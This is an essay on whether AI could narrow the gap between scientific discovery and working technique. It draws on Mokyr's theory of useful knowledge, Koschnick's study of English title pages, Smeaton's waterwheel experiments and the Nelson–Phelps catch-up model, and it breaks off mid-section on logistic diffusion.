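# Will AI Narrow the Gap Between Scientific Knowledge and Working Technique?

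## Two kinds of useful knowledge, and the steps from a finding to common use

Economic historians distinguish knowing how nature works from knowing how to make something work, and many trace modern economic growth to the exchange between the two. The best-known account comes from Joel Mokyr, an economic historian at Northwestern University who received half of the 2025 Nobel prize in economics for it. In *Long-term Economic Growth and the History of Technology*, he puts growth before the Industrial Revolution at 0.15 to 0.20 per cent a year, with frequent setbacks, and growth afterwards at 1.5 per cent or better. Medieval Europeans had invented plenty, including the mechanical clock and spectacles, but on his account they lacked an understanding of the things they worked with, so progress on their inventions tended to stall. They smelted iron and farmed, for example, with no science of metals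 or soils.

AI might help people discover new things about nature, turn findings into methods, pass methods on to people who lack them, or get methods into daily use. An AI that is very good at one of these steps may help little with another. Which step AI speeds up most matters for forecasts of a takeoff (a rapid rise in AI capability or in economic growth, caused by AI), because a burst of discoveries changes little outside the laboratory if the later steps don't speed up too.

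### Knowing what and knowing how

*Useful Knowledge as an Evolving System* (Mokyr, 2002) restricts the term "useful knowledge" to knowledge of the natural world. This excludes knowledge of law or organisation, though that also matters to growth. Mokyr divides useful knowledge into two kinds. Propositional knowledge describes and catalogues natural phenomena and the relationships between them. Prescriptive knowledge consists of instructions that someone can execute. Its unit is the technique, which has the form of a recipe, often with many conditions such as "if this happens, do that". Techniques are distinct from tools, so a pianist, a tuner and a removal man each apply a different technique to the same piano.

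A quick test for telling the two kinds apart is whether the thing existed before anyone knew of it. Neptune and the structure of DNA already existed when they were discovered, while the diesel engine and the sweetener aspartame had to be invented. Mokyr borrows another test from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, which is that a proposition can be right or wrong, whereas an action can only succeed or fail. Patent law makes roughly the same distinction, since it protects inventions but not discoveries.

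Mokyr's two categories are wider than science and technology, though he uses those terms as shorthand in interviews. Sailors who charted the trade winds, and farmers who noticed that animals pass on their traits, added to propositional knowledge without any theory of the atmosphere or of inheritance. Nuvolari (2026), in *Innovation as economic history*, picks out the eighteenth-century engineer John Smeaton as the emblematic figure of Mokyr's story. Smeaton also added to propositional knowledge when he built scale models of waterwheels and ran systematic experiments to find which design performed best under which conditions. He was much less concerned with why. Mokyr (2002), in *Why Was the Industrial Revolution a European Phenomenon?*, accordingly finds little use in the popular contrast between "science-based" and "empirical" techniques, which only reflects how formal and general the underlying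 knowledge is.

Propositional and prescriptive knowledge are sometimes hard to separate. That a technique works is itself a fact about nature, so every successful recipe also adds to propositional knowledge. Writers also classify skill differently. Nuvolari lists tacit skills under propositional knowledge, while Mokyr's own definition of prescriptive knowledge includes recipes that nobody has written down. Mokyr's classification is more convenient for tracing know-how, since a glassblower's skill is a way of doing something.

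### The epistemic base

Every technique exploits some regularity in nature, and what people know about that regularity is the technique's epistemic base. In the narrowest case, which Mokyr calls a singleton technique, people know only that the technique works. Using citrus fruit to treat scurvy came close to this. James Lind recommended it in the mid-eighteenth century, long before anyone had heard of vitamin C. Other techniques, such as magnetic resonance imaging, need a wide base before anyone can build them.

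Mokyr describes several benefits of a wider knowledge base. Researchers waste less effort on things that cannot work. Newton spent years on alchemy, which nineteenth-century chemists knew enough to avoid. Someone who knows why a method works also knows which settings to alter, so they can more easily improve it or adapt it to a new case. Widening the base further eventually brings smaller benefits. False beliefs can also help. People who believed that bad air caused malaria drained swamps, which helped reduce the disease.

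When the base is narrow, people have to guess. *Induced Technical Innovation and Medical History* (Mokyr, 1997) gives two medical cases. Europeans began using cinchona bark, the source of quinine, against malaria in the late seventeenth century, and then tried it on other fevers, where it did nothing. Edward Jenner's smallpox vaccine of 1798 succeeded, but for almost a century nobody defeated another disease the same way. Mokyr sees the same pattern before 1750 in shipbuilding, textile machinery, firearms and pumps, where improvements followed a breakthrough and then gradually stopped.

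A narrow base also makes a technique hard to defend. Mokyr uses "tightness" to mean how confident people are in a piece of knowledge and how widely they agree on it. People don't need a tight theory to accept a method if anyone can see that it works, but when seeing this takes careful statistics, they rely on whether the explanation sounds credible.

Ignaz Semmelweis, a Hungarian physician at the Vienna maternity hospital, ran into this in the 1840s. In June 1847 he had doctors and students wash their hands in chlorine before entering the ward, on the hypothesis that they were carrying matter from the corpses they dissected. *The disservice of publishing preliminary results based on a premature hypothesis* (Lynøe, Juth and Eriksson, 2025) re-examines the figures. In the first five months of 1847, about 7.8 per cent of mothers in the doctors' clinic died. (Semmelweis's own figure was 5.6 per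 cent, apparently because of an error in the number of births for February.) In the next seven months, with handwashing, the rate was 3.04 per cent, and in 1848 it was 1.27 per cent.

The 1847 result was worse than it needed to be, largely because the routine rested on a narrow base of knowledge. The hypothesis covered only corpses, so the routine did not include washing between living patients. That autumn the staff examined a woman with an infected tumour and then other women, who fell ill and died. Semmelweis later widened the hypothesis to include decaying matter from the living, but a supporter had already published the early figures and invited the heads of Europe's maternity clinics to confirm or refute them. Most responses were negative. A professor in Copenhagen objected that the small amount of matter under a fingernail could not kill anyone and that the numbers were statistical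 fluctuation. After Semmelweis left Vienna, the clinic kept up the washing only half-heartedly, and mortality peaked at 9.1 per cent in 1854.

The Nobel Prize's *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025), the popular background paper to Mokyr's award, suggests that proof of the bacteria might have given these ideas an earlier impact. That is plausible, but many European clinicians took up handwashing while rejecting the theory behind it. Lynøe and colleagues think that doctors with a modern respect for trial evidence would have accepted the results if Semmelweis had presented handwashing without a hypothesis about why it worked. *Shattering the Myth of Semmelweis* (2022) argues that Semmelweis was a much weaker reasoner than philosophers have assumed, which would make the rejection less puzzling. The surgeon Joseph Lister won rapid acceptance for an antiseptic procedure aimed at the air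 above the wound because it fit his colleagues' existing, mistaken belief that bad air carried disease.

### Access cost, codification and tacit knowledge

Mokyr defines a society's knowledge as everything its members know or have stored in books and other devices, so a society knows something even if only one member does. Everyone else faces an access cost, which covers finding out whether an answer exists, locating it, acquiring it and checking that it is correct. The access cost that usually matters is the lowest one any member faces. Few people can follow Schrödinger's equation, but an engineer who needs it can ask a physicist. Printing, technical encyclopaedias and the seventeenth-century habit of publishing scientific results openly all lowered access costs.

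Codification means putting know-how into words, drawings or code so that others can use it without its owner's help. It is never complete. A recipe works only if the cook knows how much a cup is and when water is boiling. A manual that explained those terms would need its own manual, and eventually the reader would need to know something that nobody has written down.

The rest is tacit knowledge, which people pick up by imitation and practice. They could write some of it down but don't find it worth the trouble. Mokyr uses the term "competence" for what a person needs to carry out someone else's recipe. He compares the difference between competence and invention to the difference between playing Beethoven's *Hammerklavier* sonata and composing it.

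### From the vacuum to the diesel engine

In the history of the steam engine, science and technique each advanced the other. In 1643 Evangelista Torricelli discovered that the atmosphere exerts pressure. Otto von Guericke then built the first vacuum pump, a technique that let people create a vacuum and experiment on it. *The Past and Future of Innovation*, Mokyr's Nobel lecture (2025), traces a line from this work to Denis Papin's model steam engine of 1707.

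These findings, together with some knowledge of how steam behaves, give the working principle of the early engines. Steam fills a cylinder below a piston. As the steam cools, it condenses into a much smaller volume and leaves a partial vacuum, and outside air pressure pushes the piston down. Someone who believed that a vacuum could not exist, or that air had no weight, would have had little reason to try this. Thomas Newcomen had a working engine by 1712.

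Then physicists learned from the engine. Nuvolari recounts that Sadi Carnot's theory followed on from a debate among engineers in the early nineteenth century over the merits of high-pressure and low-pressure engines. Carnot wanted to know the most work an engine could get out of heat. In modern notation, an engine that takes in heat at absolute temperature T₁ and gives it off at a lower temperature T₂ can turn at most the fraction 1 − T₂/T₁ of that heat into work, whatever substance it runs on. James Joule and Rudolf Clausius helped complete the science of thermodynamics. Rudolf Diesel, who understood it, designed an engine that compresses air until it is hot enough to ignite the fuel. Combustion inside the cylinder reaches a much higher temperature than a boiler can, and by Carnot's formula a higher T₁ raises the maximum efficiency.

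In a 2025 Aventine interview, *What History Tells Us About the Promise of AI*, Mokyr says that science owes more to the steam engine than the engine owes to science. Historians long held the stronger view that science did little for any technology before the later nineteenth century. One well-chosen example cannot show how common such loops between science and technology were, and economists have only recently tested the question statistically.

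### Four steps and three gaps

The route from a finding to common use has four steps.

1. Discovery adds to propositional knowledge, as Torricelli did.
2. Conversion turns what people know into a first working technique, such as Newcomen's engine.
3. Codification and transmission bring the know-how to people other than the inventor, through drawings and manuals, through training, or through skilled workers who move.
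4. Adoption puts the technique into ordinary use, in one firm, hospital or household after another.

These steps do not always happen in order. Handwashing saved lives in Vienna before anyone there could have explained why, and the steam engine came a century before thermodynamics. Completing one step also does not guarantee the next. Mokyr argues that knowledge creates opportunities but does not force a society to take them.

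"The gap" between knowledge and technique can therefore mean three things, which notation from Mokyr's paper on medicine helps to distinguish. Let Sᵢ be what person *i* knows, and let Ω = S₁ ∪ S₂ ∪ … ∪ Sₙ be what the whole society knows. Ω makes a set of techniques λ feasible. The techniques that people actually use form a smaller set δ within λ.

The gap between Ω and λ is the gap between a finding and the first technique that uses it. From Vesalius in the sixteenth century onwards, anatomists greatly improved the understanding of the human body, but for some three hundred years doctors could do very little with that knowledge. Mokyr judges that doctors in 1850 were hardly better at preventing or curing disease than doctors in Roman times.

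Ω and λ are unions of what individuals know, so a technique is included once a single person knows it, and the gap between places that have the technique and places that lack it does not appear. Mokyr therefore needs a separate measure, "density", which is roughly the share of all knowledge that people hold in common. A French company founded in the 1680s cast superior plate glass by pouring it over a perfectly smooth metal table. The idea was simple but hard to carry out, and British makers tried for many decades to copy it without matching the quality. Meiji Japan later faced the same gap across whole industries at once.

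The gap between λ and δ is the gap between the techniques available and the techniques in use. Most of it is harmless. Only a small minority of the feasible ways to make a pencil or treat pneumonia are in use at any moment, and many of the others cost more or work worse. The gap is harmful when a better method goes unused or a bad one stays in use. Doctors kept bleeding patients deep into the nineteenth century, after belief in the theory of bodily humours behind the practice had waned. A country can also be good at putting techniques to use without leading in invention. Gas lighting, chlorine bleaching and the Jacquard loom came from the Continent but were first widely used in Britain.

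### What Mokyr and the Nobel committee have said about AI

The public statements that apply this framework to AI do not all concern the same step. In its one sentence on the subject, the Nobel Prize paper says Mokyr's work shows that AI could strengthen the feedback between the two kinds of knowledge and so speed up the accumulation of both. That sentence is about discovery and conversion. "Shows" is too strong, because the history can establish that the feedback mattered in the past but not that AI strengthens it, and the paper offers no evidence on AI's effect. The paper also says that without practical and commercial knowledge, ideas stay on the drawing board, as Leonardo's helicopter did, but it does not suggest that AI will supply any of that knowledge. Anna Dreber Almenberg, quoted by the Stockholm School of Economics, was more conditional, saying that AI could make growth more sustained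 if people use it to extend scientific understanding and if new inventions follow.

Mokyr's Nobel lecture deals more with discovery than with technique. Much of it is about instruments, such as Joseph Jackson Lister's microscope lens of 1830, which corrected blur and false colour so that biologists could see bacteria clearly. Mokyr presents AI as the next such instrument and calls it "a fabulous RA", or research assistant. His examples include the 2.2 million new crystal structures identified by GNoME, a Google DeepMind system. A predicted crystal is propositional knowledge, and anyone who wants to use it in a battery still needs a way to make the crystal.

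In the lecture, Mokyr worries about the later steps toward common use. He asks whether institutions can adapt in time to technology that changes faster and faster. In the past they usually did, but slowly. The full text appeared in the American Economic Review in July 2026. In its conclusion, reprinted on the blog Conversable Economist, Mokyr has little doubt that science, robotics and machine learning can produce the knowledge needed to cope with climate change and ageing populations. But he doubts that public and private institutions will recognise the danger soon enough to act. If he is right, faster discovery will not remove the main obstacle, which is slow institutional response.

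In November 2026 Mokyr instead stressed how easily people can get at existing knowledge. On Chicago Booth Review's podcast *Capitalisn't*, the journalist Bethany McLean asked him what would follow if AI mainly regurgitated what humans already know. He replied that much innovation recombines existing ideas, that people can only recombine ideas they know exist, and that more accessible knowledge makes this easier. On this argument, AI contributes to transmission, and it also helps with conversion when an engineer in one trade learns what another trade has long known. The argument would hold even if AI never discovered anything.

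Of the claims made about AI in these terms, this one probably has the strongest basis in Mokyr's older theory, which already counts easy access to existing techniques among the causes of invention. It is still not a forecast. When Aventine asked Mokyr how AI would change the world, he compared the question to asking Newcomen the same about the steam engine. The definition of access cost also complicates the claim, because it includes the effort of checking an answer. A system that finds and explains an answer in seconds makes most of the access cost very small, but a user who cannot tell whether the answer is right may spend more effort checking it than the search used to take.

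## Whether theory and practice fed each other in the Industrial Revolution

The feedback hypothesis makes a stronger claim than that science and engineering sometimes helped each other. Mokyr defines positive feedback as a state in which "growth in one increases the marginal product of the other", where marginal product means what a little more work yields. If a new fact about heat makes next year's work on engines more fruitful, and better engines then make the following year's physics more fruitful, each advance raises the return on the next. If help goes in only one direction, engineers eventually use up the new fact and progress slows again.

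Mokyr thinks that for most of history the feedback between theory and practice was neutral or even negative. The economist Julius Koschnick gives several examples of negative feedback in *Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth?* (2026). Before Galileo published on the subject in 1638, builders assumed that a large ship or bridge could copy the proportions of a small one. Doubling every dimension multiplies the weight by eight but the cross-section of each beam only by four, so the larger structure may break. The doctrine that nature abhors a vacuum implied that a suction pump could raise water to any height, but pumps failed at about ten metres. Practice also misled theorists. Early telescopes made stars look like small discs, and astronomers who took the discs for the stars' true size had an argument against Copernicus, because in his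 system the stars would have to be implausibly large.

The hypothesis therefore predicts that the effect of each kind of knowledge on the other was negative or absent before about 1700, began to turn positive in the early eighteenth century, and was positive in both directions by about 1750.

### Scientists or craftsmen

Historians have disagreed since at least the 1950s about whether science mattered to the Industrial Revolution. Robert Schofield, A. E. Musson, Eric Robinson and Margaret Jacob held that it did, while Peter Mathias, Rupert Hall and Cormac Ó Gráda thought the science of the time was too undeveloped to have had much direct effect. The first group could point to Josiah Wedgwood, who applied his study of chemistry to making pottery, and to dyers who were running controlled experiments by the end of the eighteenth century, but case studies like these could not settle the matter.

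If science did little, skilled craftsmen are the obvious alternative explanation, and some of the best evidence for their role comes from Mokyr himself. Meisenzahl and Mokyr (2011), in *The Rate and Direction of Invention in the British Industrial Revolution*, distinguish major inventors from "tweakers", who debugged and adapted other people's inventions, and from implementers, who could build, install and repair machines without inventing anything. James Watt needed both tweakers and implementers. He complained in 1765 that smith-work was his main obstacle to building engines, and he later relied on John Wilkinson to bore cylinders accurately enough and on employees such as William Murdoch for improvements.

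Meisenzahl and Mokyr collected biographies of 759 technically able people born between 1660 and 1830, most of them less prominent than the famous inventors. Of those whose training they could establish, two thirds had served an apprenticeship and about a quarter had attended university. Forty per cent of all 759 never took out a patent. The sample over-represents successful people, because a mechanic had to do something notable to leave a record, and pure implementers are mostly missing. Even so, these careers offer little evidence that the people who made the machines work had learned their trade from natural philosophers.

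In *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution*, Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda (2023) compared the counties of England between the 1760s and the 1830s. Industry grew in the counties that began with low wages and high mechanical skill. Literacy, banks and nearby coal explained little. In the working-paper version, Kelly and colleagues explain the growth of the textile industry across 41 counties and single out skill in metalworking.

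Textiles were an unusual industry. Richard Arkwright had trained as a wigmaker and Edmund Cartwright as a clergyman. Meisenzahl and Mokyr found no record of training for about four fifths of the textile people in their sample, and they judge that the industry's mechanical problems, though often delicate, called for little formal learning. They warn against drawing conclusions about the whole economy from textiles, which made up only a quarter of their sample. The county study is good evidence that metalworkers mattered to cotton and wool, but much weaker evidence on whether physics mattered to engines or chemistry to glass. We also can't learn much from a county's literacy rate about the few people there who read scientific books.

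Meisenzahl and Mokyr do not think craftsmen could have started the Industrial Revolution alone, either, because skilled artisans had flourished in Europe since the late Middle Ages without doing so. On this view, asking whether scientists or craftsmen deserve the credit is partly a mistake, since each made the other's work more valuable. This is close to the feedback hypothesis, but it is an argument from complementarity, and researchers still had to measure the effect.

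### Scoring title pages

Koschnick made the first attempt to measure whether theory and practice fed each other, in a paper whose current version dates from November 2026. Economists usually trace the flow of ideas through citations, but these don't exist in usable form for most books of this period, so Koschnick used title pages. English publishers printed what amounted to a short abstract on them, about 55 words on average. The title page of a 1728 algebra primer, for example, lists the types of equation the book covers and includes a promise that readers can learn to solve them without a teacher. The data consist of 285,985 titles printed between 1600 and 1800 and short descriptions of patents from 1700 onwards.

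Only a small part of this material bears directly on the hypothesis. Koschnick classes 6,266 titles as propositional knowledge (applied physics, astronomy, mathematics, chemistry and encyclopaedias) and 4,784 as prescriptive knowledge (technical works, navigation, scientific instruments and patents). Medicine and the other life sciences are in neither group because the study concentrates on mechanical industry.

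The scoring uses a language model that turns each title into a list of 768 numbers, so that titles with similar meanings get similar lists. A model trained on modern text would misinterpret some titles. It might fail to link "fire engine" to steam engines, or to treat phlogiston as the ordinary chemical term it once was. Koschnick therefore took a model that other researchers had trained largely on early modern English and trained it further on the titles and patents.

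A title counts as innovative if later work in its field resembles it more than earlier work did:

Innovation = similarity to the field's next 20 years ÷ similarity to the field's past

In each half of the ratio the score uses only the 20 most similar titles, so that irrelevant or misfiled books don't distort it. The measure of borrowing works in a similar way. For a technical title it asks how close the title comes to recent theory, compared with the technical titles most like it from the previous 20 years:

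Received spillover = the title's similarity to recent theory ÷ its peers' similarity to recent theory

For a theoretical title, recent technical works take the place of recent theory. Koschnick then estimates two elasticities for each twenty-year period, one in each direction. In the direction from theory to practice, the elasticity is

β = ∂ ln(innovation in technique) / ∂ ln(spillover from theory)

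which is roughly the percentage change in innovation that goes with a one per cent change in borrowing. The comparison controls for the length of the title and for general differences between subjects and between years. A positive β in both directions is what Mokyr's definition requires.

### What the titles show

Before 1720, technical titles that drew more on theory were less innovative than others. The relationship changed sign around 1720–1739 and was positive from 1740. By 1760–1779, a doubling of spillovers from theory went with 10.6 per cent more innovation in technical titles (an elasticity of 0.146). Borrowing from practice made no difference to how innovative theoretical titles were before 1740, but by 1760–1779 a doubling of spillovers from practice went with 8.3 per cent more innovation.

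This matches Mokyr's timetable closely. The early negative result is perhaps more interesting, since no one would expect it from a simple story of scientific progress. Koschnick looked at the titles behind it and found that many borrowed from traditional medicine or farming rather than experimental physics. Others described devices that nobody could have run at a profit, such as a burning glass for melting metals.

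Koschnick tested whether the model had picked up a change in writing style by using placebo fields, which should have had no effect. Borrowing from poetry, drama, travel writing and similar subjects showed no upward trend, and borrowing from philosophy or law stayed close to zero. Koschnick then tried all 44 remaining subjects in the catalogue. For 1760–1779, none had as large an effect as the two kinds of useful knowledge had on each other. For 1740–1759, only medicine did, and it is arguably propositional knowledge. The p-value for the later period is 0.022, about as low as a ranking test can go with so few fields. The main results also held when another language model rewrote every title in a plain style.

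Koschnick also ran the test on patents alone, which are closer to industry than books are. In the patents, the link with theory appears only after 1760, when a doubling of spillovers went with about 9.4 per cent more innovation. The link was strongest in engines, metallurgy, mining, glass, pottery, food and ships. Koschnick found no significant effect in textiles and suggests that tinkering may have mattered more there. Textiles are also the industry that best supports the case for craftsmen, so both sides of the old dispute may have been right about the industries they knew best.

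The size of these effects is hard to interpret. "Innovation" here means resemblance to later titles, so a book could score highly because it was prominent, even if it was wrong. The borrowing index is a ratio that is probably near one for most titles, so a doubling would be a far larger change than authors normally showed. Individual scores are also very noisy. Their raw correlation with later citations of the same patents is only 0.02 for 1720–1799. Koschnick points out that even modern measures of innovation agree poorly with one another, and this kind of noise matters less in an average over some three thousand titles. But the figures are better evidence of the direction and timing of the change than of how much growth it produced.

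Koschnick presents the results as associations. The borrowing need not have caused the innovation, because able authors may both read widely and write influential books. This would not easily explain why wide reading went with less innovative technique before 1720, unless the kind of person who borrowed from theory also changed. The results also depend somewhat on how patents are treated. Koschnick leaves them out of the borrowing index because contemporaries could hardly consult them, since a reader had to know the patentee's name to find the document. When patents are included, the 1760–1779 coefficient is no longer statistically significant.

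The test also stops around 1780, before most of the factories and steam engines, because the innovation score needs twenty years of later titles. A study of texts misses what craftsmen knew but never published, which is most of what the tweakers contributed. The data are also almost entirely English. Mokyr has conceded elsewhere that it is hard to see why only Britain had an industrial revolution when other European nations took part in the same intellectual movement. A positive feedback loop in English books could explain the difference only if French or German books lacked one, and nobody has yet run the test on them. Britain's supply of mechanics is still the better candidate for what set it apart.

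### How wrong theories improved the waterwheel

The waterwheel helps explain how theory could be useful well before it was correct. Eighteenth-century mill builders chose between two main designs. In an undershot wheel, the stream strikes paddles at the bottom, while in an overshot wheel, water enters buckets near the top and its weight turns the wheel.

In 1704 the French mathematician Antoine Parent worked out how fast an undershot wheel should turn. He assumed that the force on a paddle is proportional to the square of the difference between the stream's speed, V, and the paddle's speed, v. Power is force times speed, so the wheel's power is proportional to (V − v)²v, which is greatest when v is one third of V. On this assumption, the best possible wheel would capture 4/27 of the stream's power, or about 15 per cent. *From the water wheel to turbines and hydroelectricity* (Viollet, 2017)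 puts the efficiency of ordinary traditional wheels at 30 to 40 per cent, so millers were already exceeding the theory's maximum.

Other theorists did no better. Bernard Forest de Bélidor tried to show that water does six times more work flowing under a wheel than over it, while John Desaguliers strongly preferred the overshot wheel. The mathematician Antoine de Parcieux also favoured overshot wheels for some pumps at Crécy. According to a University of Houston essay, he was right, but his calculations were wrong.

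Their disagreement gave Smeaton a precise question to answer with model experiments. *An Experimental Enquiry concerning the Natural Powers of Water and Wind*, which he read to the Royal Society in 1759, describes a model wheel about two feet across. An assistant could keep the water in a tank at a constant height with a hand pump, and the number of strokes gave the amount of water used. The wheel wound up a cord that lifted a pan of weights. In one series, the wheel made 45 turns a minute with four pounds in the pan and 30 with eight pounds, and stopped at twelve. Multiplying weight by turns showed that eight pounds was the best load.

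Friction could have spoiled the comparison, so Smeaton hung a weight that pulled the wheel in its normal direction, and adjusted the weight until the wheel turned equally fast with and without the water. The weight then exactly cancelled the friction, and the rim moved at the same speed as the water.

In 27 series of trials with undershot wheels and 16 with overshot ones, Smeaton found that undershot wheels delivered about a third of the water's power and overshot wheels about two thirds. The best speed for undershot paddles was about two fifths of the stream's speed, rather than the one third that theory predicted, and the force on them was more than double the predicted value. Smeaton realized that the theory failed because it assumed an open river, where water could escape around the paddle. In a mill's narrow channel, the water can only get away by moving along with the wheel.

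This correction also helped theorists. If the channel forces all the water to slow from V to v, the force is proportional to V − v, not to its square. The wheel's power is then proportional to (V − v)v, which peaks when the paddles move at half the speed of the stream. Jean-Charles Borda reached that figure in 1767. Smeaton's comparison of the two wheels also raised a puzzle for physics, because reasoning alone suggested that the same water falling the same distance should do the same work in either wheel. Smeaton concluded that water loses part of its power when it strikes a paddle, because the blow changes the water's shape. In *Of the quantity and proportion of mechanical power* (1776), he took up the related question of how much power it takes to set a heavy body moving.

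Koschnick, drawing on the historian Terry Reynolds, puts the efficiency of the new kind of wheel at 60 to 80 per cent. That range covers both Smeaton's designs and the curved-paddle wheel for which Jean-Victor Poncelet won a French prize in 1825. Viollet gives 80 to 90 per cent for the iron wheels of the late nineteenth century. Overshot wheels were already old in Smeaton's time, so part of the improvement came from knowing which wheel to build. Reynolds argues that the early predictions, though usually wrong, helped engineers see where to look for improvements. Before that, a builder could only change something and see whether the mill ran better.

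The same paper shows the risk of relying on untested theory. Parent had also calculated the best angle for windmill sails, and geometers accepted his answer for many years. When Smeaton tried that angle on a model, it gave the worst result of all the arrangements he tested. The angles that millers commonly used for flat sails produced about 45 per cent more power. A miller who followed the mathematicians' advice would have lost power, a negative spillover from theory to practice.

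### What connected the two sides

Smeaton could do this work partly because of his unusual training. He made mathematical instruments before he designed mills, according to the Mills Archive's *John Smeaton F.R.S. (1724–1792)*, and he was a fellow of the Royal Society by the time he presented the results. Koschnick's data suggest that such connections mattered more widely. Between 1740 and 1779, technical titles by fellows of the Royal Society scored 8.7 per cent higher on borrowing from theory than comparable titles by others. For members of the Society of Arts, which offered prizes for useful inventions, the figure was 13.3 per cent. Authors who had attended Oxford or Cambridge also borrowed more. Engineers as a group did so only when Koschnick extended the period to 1800.

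Koschnick also examined what made borrowing more useful. He scored each title by how close its wording came to the vocabulary of precise measurement, with terms such as calibration and standardised scales. For technical titles that scored one standard deviation above average, the elasticity with respect to theory was about 0.13, compared with 0.10 for the average title. When theorists borrowed from technical works, Newtonian mechanics and the experimental method seem to have helped more than measurement. The three vocabularies overlap, so their effects are hard to separate, but the importance of measurement fits the waterwheel case, where Parent's formula became useful once somebody could count pump strokes and cancel out friction.

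Mokyr expects AI to make existing knowledge easier to access, but that would not be enough for it to do this connecting work. A language model can probably do much of what membership of a learned society did for an eighteenth-century author. But authors before 1720 were already borrowing from theory, and their work was less innovative for it. If an AI system had explained Parent's sail angle to every miller in 1720, for example, it would have made their windmills worse. Easier access increases borrowing without necessarily making it more useful, and the feedback hypothesis is about how useful it is.

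The benefit depends on testing. AI can help design an experiment like Smeaton's and analyse the readings, and where simulations are accurate it may make the model wheel and tank unnecessary. Otherwise, a person or robot still has to build and run the apparatus. Smeaton also distrusted models, so he held back his results for about six years until he had tried them in full-size mills. Even if AI shortened the model experiments to an afternoon, the full-size trials would remain, as would the kind of metalwork that delayed Watt.

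Economists could look for this effect directly, since Koschnick's innovation score works better on modern text than on old title pages. Among American patents filed between 1990 and 2019, a one per cent higher score was associated with 3.7 per cent more later citations. Researchers could use the same method to test whether papers and patents written with AI borrow more across the divide between theory and practice, and whether those that borrow more are also more innovative.

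## A model in which faster discovery widens the gap

Suppose AI speeds up both invention and the adoption of inventions. Whether the gap between ordinary practice and the best known technique then narrows depends on which one AI speeds up more, and on whether we measure the gap in levels or in years. Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, set out a model simple enough to work through by hand.

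Richard Nelson and Edmund Phelps wanted to explain why education matters for growth. American farmers with more schooling tended to adopt profitable new methods earlier. Nelson and Phelps thought this was because these farmers could follow the farm journals and tell good ideas from bad ones. A farmer who got less out of the journals was prudent to wait until better-educated friends had tried the method. Nelson and Phelps admitted that some of the correlation might be spurious, because prosperous and progressive families both educate their children and farm well.

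### The catch-up equation

The model has two levels of technology. T is the level an economy would reach if every new technique spread instantly, and A is the level it has in practice. T counts techniques rather than findings, so "faster discovery" here means faster growth in T, which requires both making discoveries and turning them into techniques.

T grows at a constant rate g. Practice catches up at a speed that depends on how far behind it is:

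dA/dt = φ(T − A)

Dividing by A gives the growth rate of practice, φ(T/A − 1). The speed of absorption, φ, is the fraction of the gap that would close in a year if T stayed constant. In the original paper, φ rises with education.

If the gap is wide, A grows faster than T and the gap narrows. If it is small, A grows more slowly and the gap widens. The ratio settles where A also grows at rate g, so g = φ(T/A − 1), and therefore

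T/A = 1 + g/φ

To express the gap in years, we ask how long ago T stood at today's level of A. Since T grows at rate g, the answer is

lag = ln(T/A) / g

The table gives both measures for four cases. The last column shows how much practice improves in the first ten years if the economy starts in the top row's steady state and g or φ then changes all at once. The rates are illustrative.

| Case | g | φ | T above A | Lag | Rise in A over ten years |
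|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2% | 5% | 40% | 16.8 years | 22% |
| Faster discovery only | 6% | 5% | 120% | 13.1 years | 38% |
| Faster absorption only | 2% | 15% | 13% | 6.3 years | 46% |
| Both faster | 6% | 15% | 40% | 5.6 years | 82% |

### Levels and years

When only discovery speeds up, practice falls further behind in levels but gets closer in years. This is possible because thirteen years at 6 per cent produce more progress than seventeen years at 2 per cent. Trebling both rates runs the same history three times as fast, so the ratio of T to A stays the same and the lag falls to a third.

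Under this equation, an improvement takes 1/φ years on average to enter practice, which is 20 years whether g is 2 or 6 per cent. The lag in the second row is shorter, even though adoption is no faster, because A is an average over old and new methods. When T grows quickly, the newest methods are so much better that their few users pull the average up.

Economists do measure gaps in years. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito (2006), in *World Technology Usage Lags*, ask how long ago the United States last used a technology as intensively as another country does now. Uruguay's electricity output per head in 1990, for example, matched the American figure for 1949, a lag of 41 years. Measuring in years allows comparisons between technologies that have different units. But a gap can shrink in years without shrinking in relative size. Between 1950 and 2000, the countries furthest behind the United States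 in income tended to cut their lag by the most years, even though standard studies do not find that poor countries in general grew faster than rich ones. A country can match a century of earlier American growth in fifty years without growing faster than America does over those same fifty years, because American growth used to be slower.

The gap in levels is more informative for most purposes because it measures how much better people could do with existing methods. The lag in years describes how old current practice is, but it could fall because of faster absorption or just faster discovery.

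### Which rate AI would have to raise

Faster discovery takes time to reach practice. In the second row of the table, A is growing at only about 3.3 per cent a year after five years and 4.2 per cent after ten. Faster absorption raises growth in practice to 6 per cent at once, because there is already a backlog of unused technique. Growth then falls back towards 2 per cent as the backlog runs down. With these numbers, faster absorption alone gives the better result for the first twelve years. Faster discovery does better from then on, because faster absorption adds only a one-off gain of about 24 per cent.

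The two also make each other more valuable. Nelson and Phelps showed that the return to education rises with g, and the same is true of anything else that raises φ. In the long run, a 1 per cent increase in φ raises A by g/(g + φ) per cent, which is 0.29 per cent when g is 2 per cent and 0.55 per cent when g is 6 per cent. If T stood still, practice would eventually catch up anyway, and a higher φ would only make that happen sooner. So if AI mainly speeds up invention, work on getting inventions into use becomes more worthwhile.

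Forecasters disagree about how AI will affect φ. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, calls this the "diffusion crux". Some expect that automating part of the world's mental work will speed up adoption itself, which would raise φ along with g. Others expect regulatory approval, liability, reorganisation and infrastructure to delay adoption however capable AI becomes, which would leave φ roughly where it is. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) applies nearly the same catch-up equation to AI itself, for a country that imports it. In that model, the speed of catching up depends on how open the country is to trade and how well its industries and workers can absorb the technology.

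### When practice cannot keep up

In the catch-up equation, absorption speeds up in proportion to the gap, however wide it gets, so practice always ends up growing as fast as T. Nelson and Phelps also considered a simpler model in which every technique comes into use after the same number of years. In that model, trebling g leaves the lag at 17 years and widens the gap to 174 per cent. They thought a fixed lag unreasonable, because people should adopt a new technique sooner when it is more profitable. The objection is a good one, but it doesn't follow that absorption can speed up without limit.

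Benhabib and Spiegel (2002), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, a draft of a handbook chapter they published in 2005, examine an alternative called logistic diffusion. They also let each country innovate for itself. Without that term, the growth rate of practice is

φ(1 − A/T)

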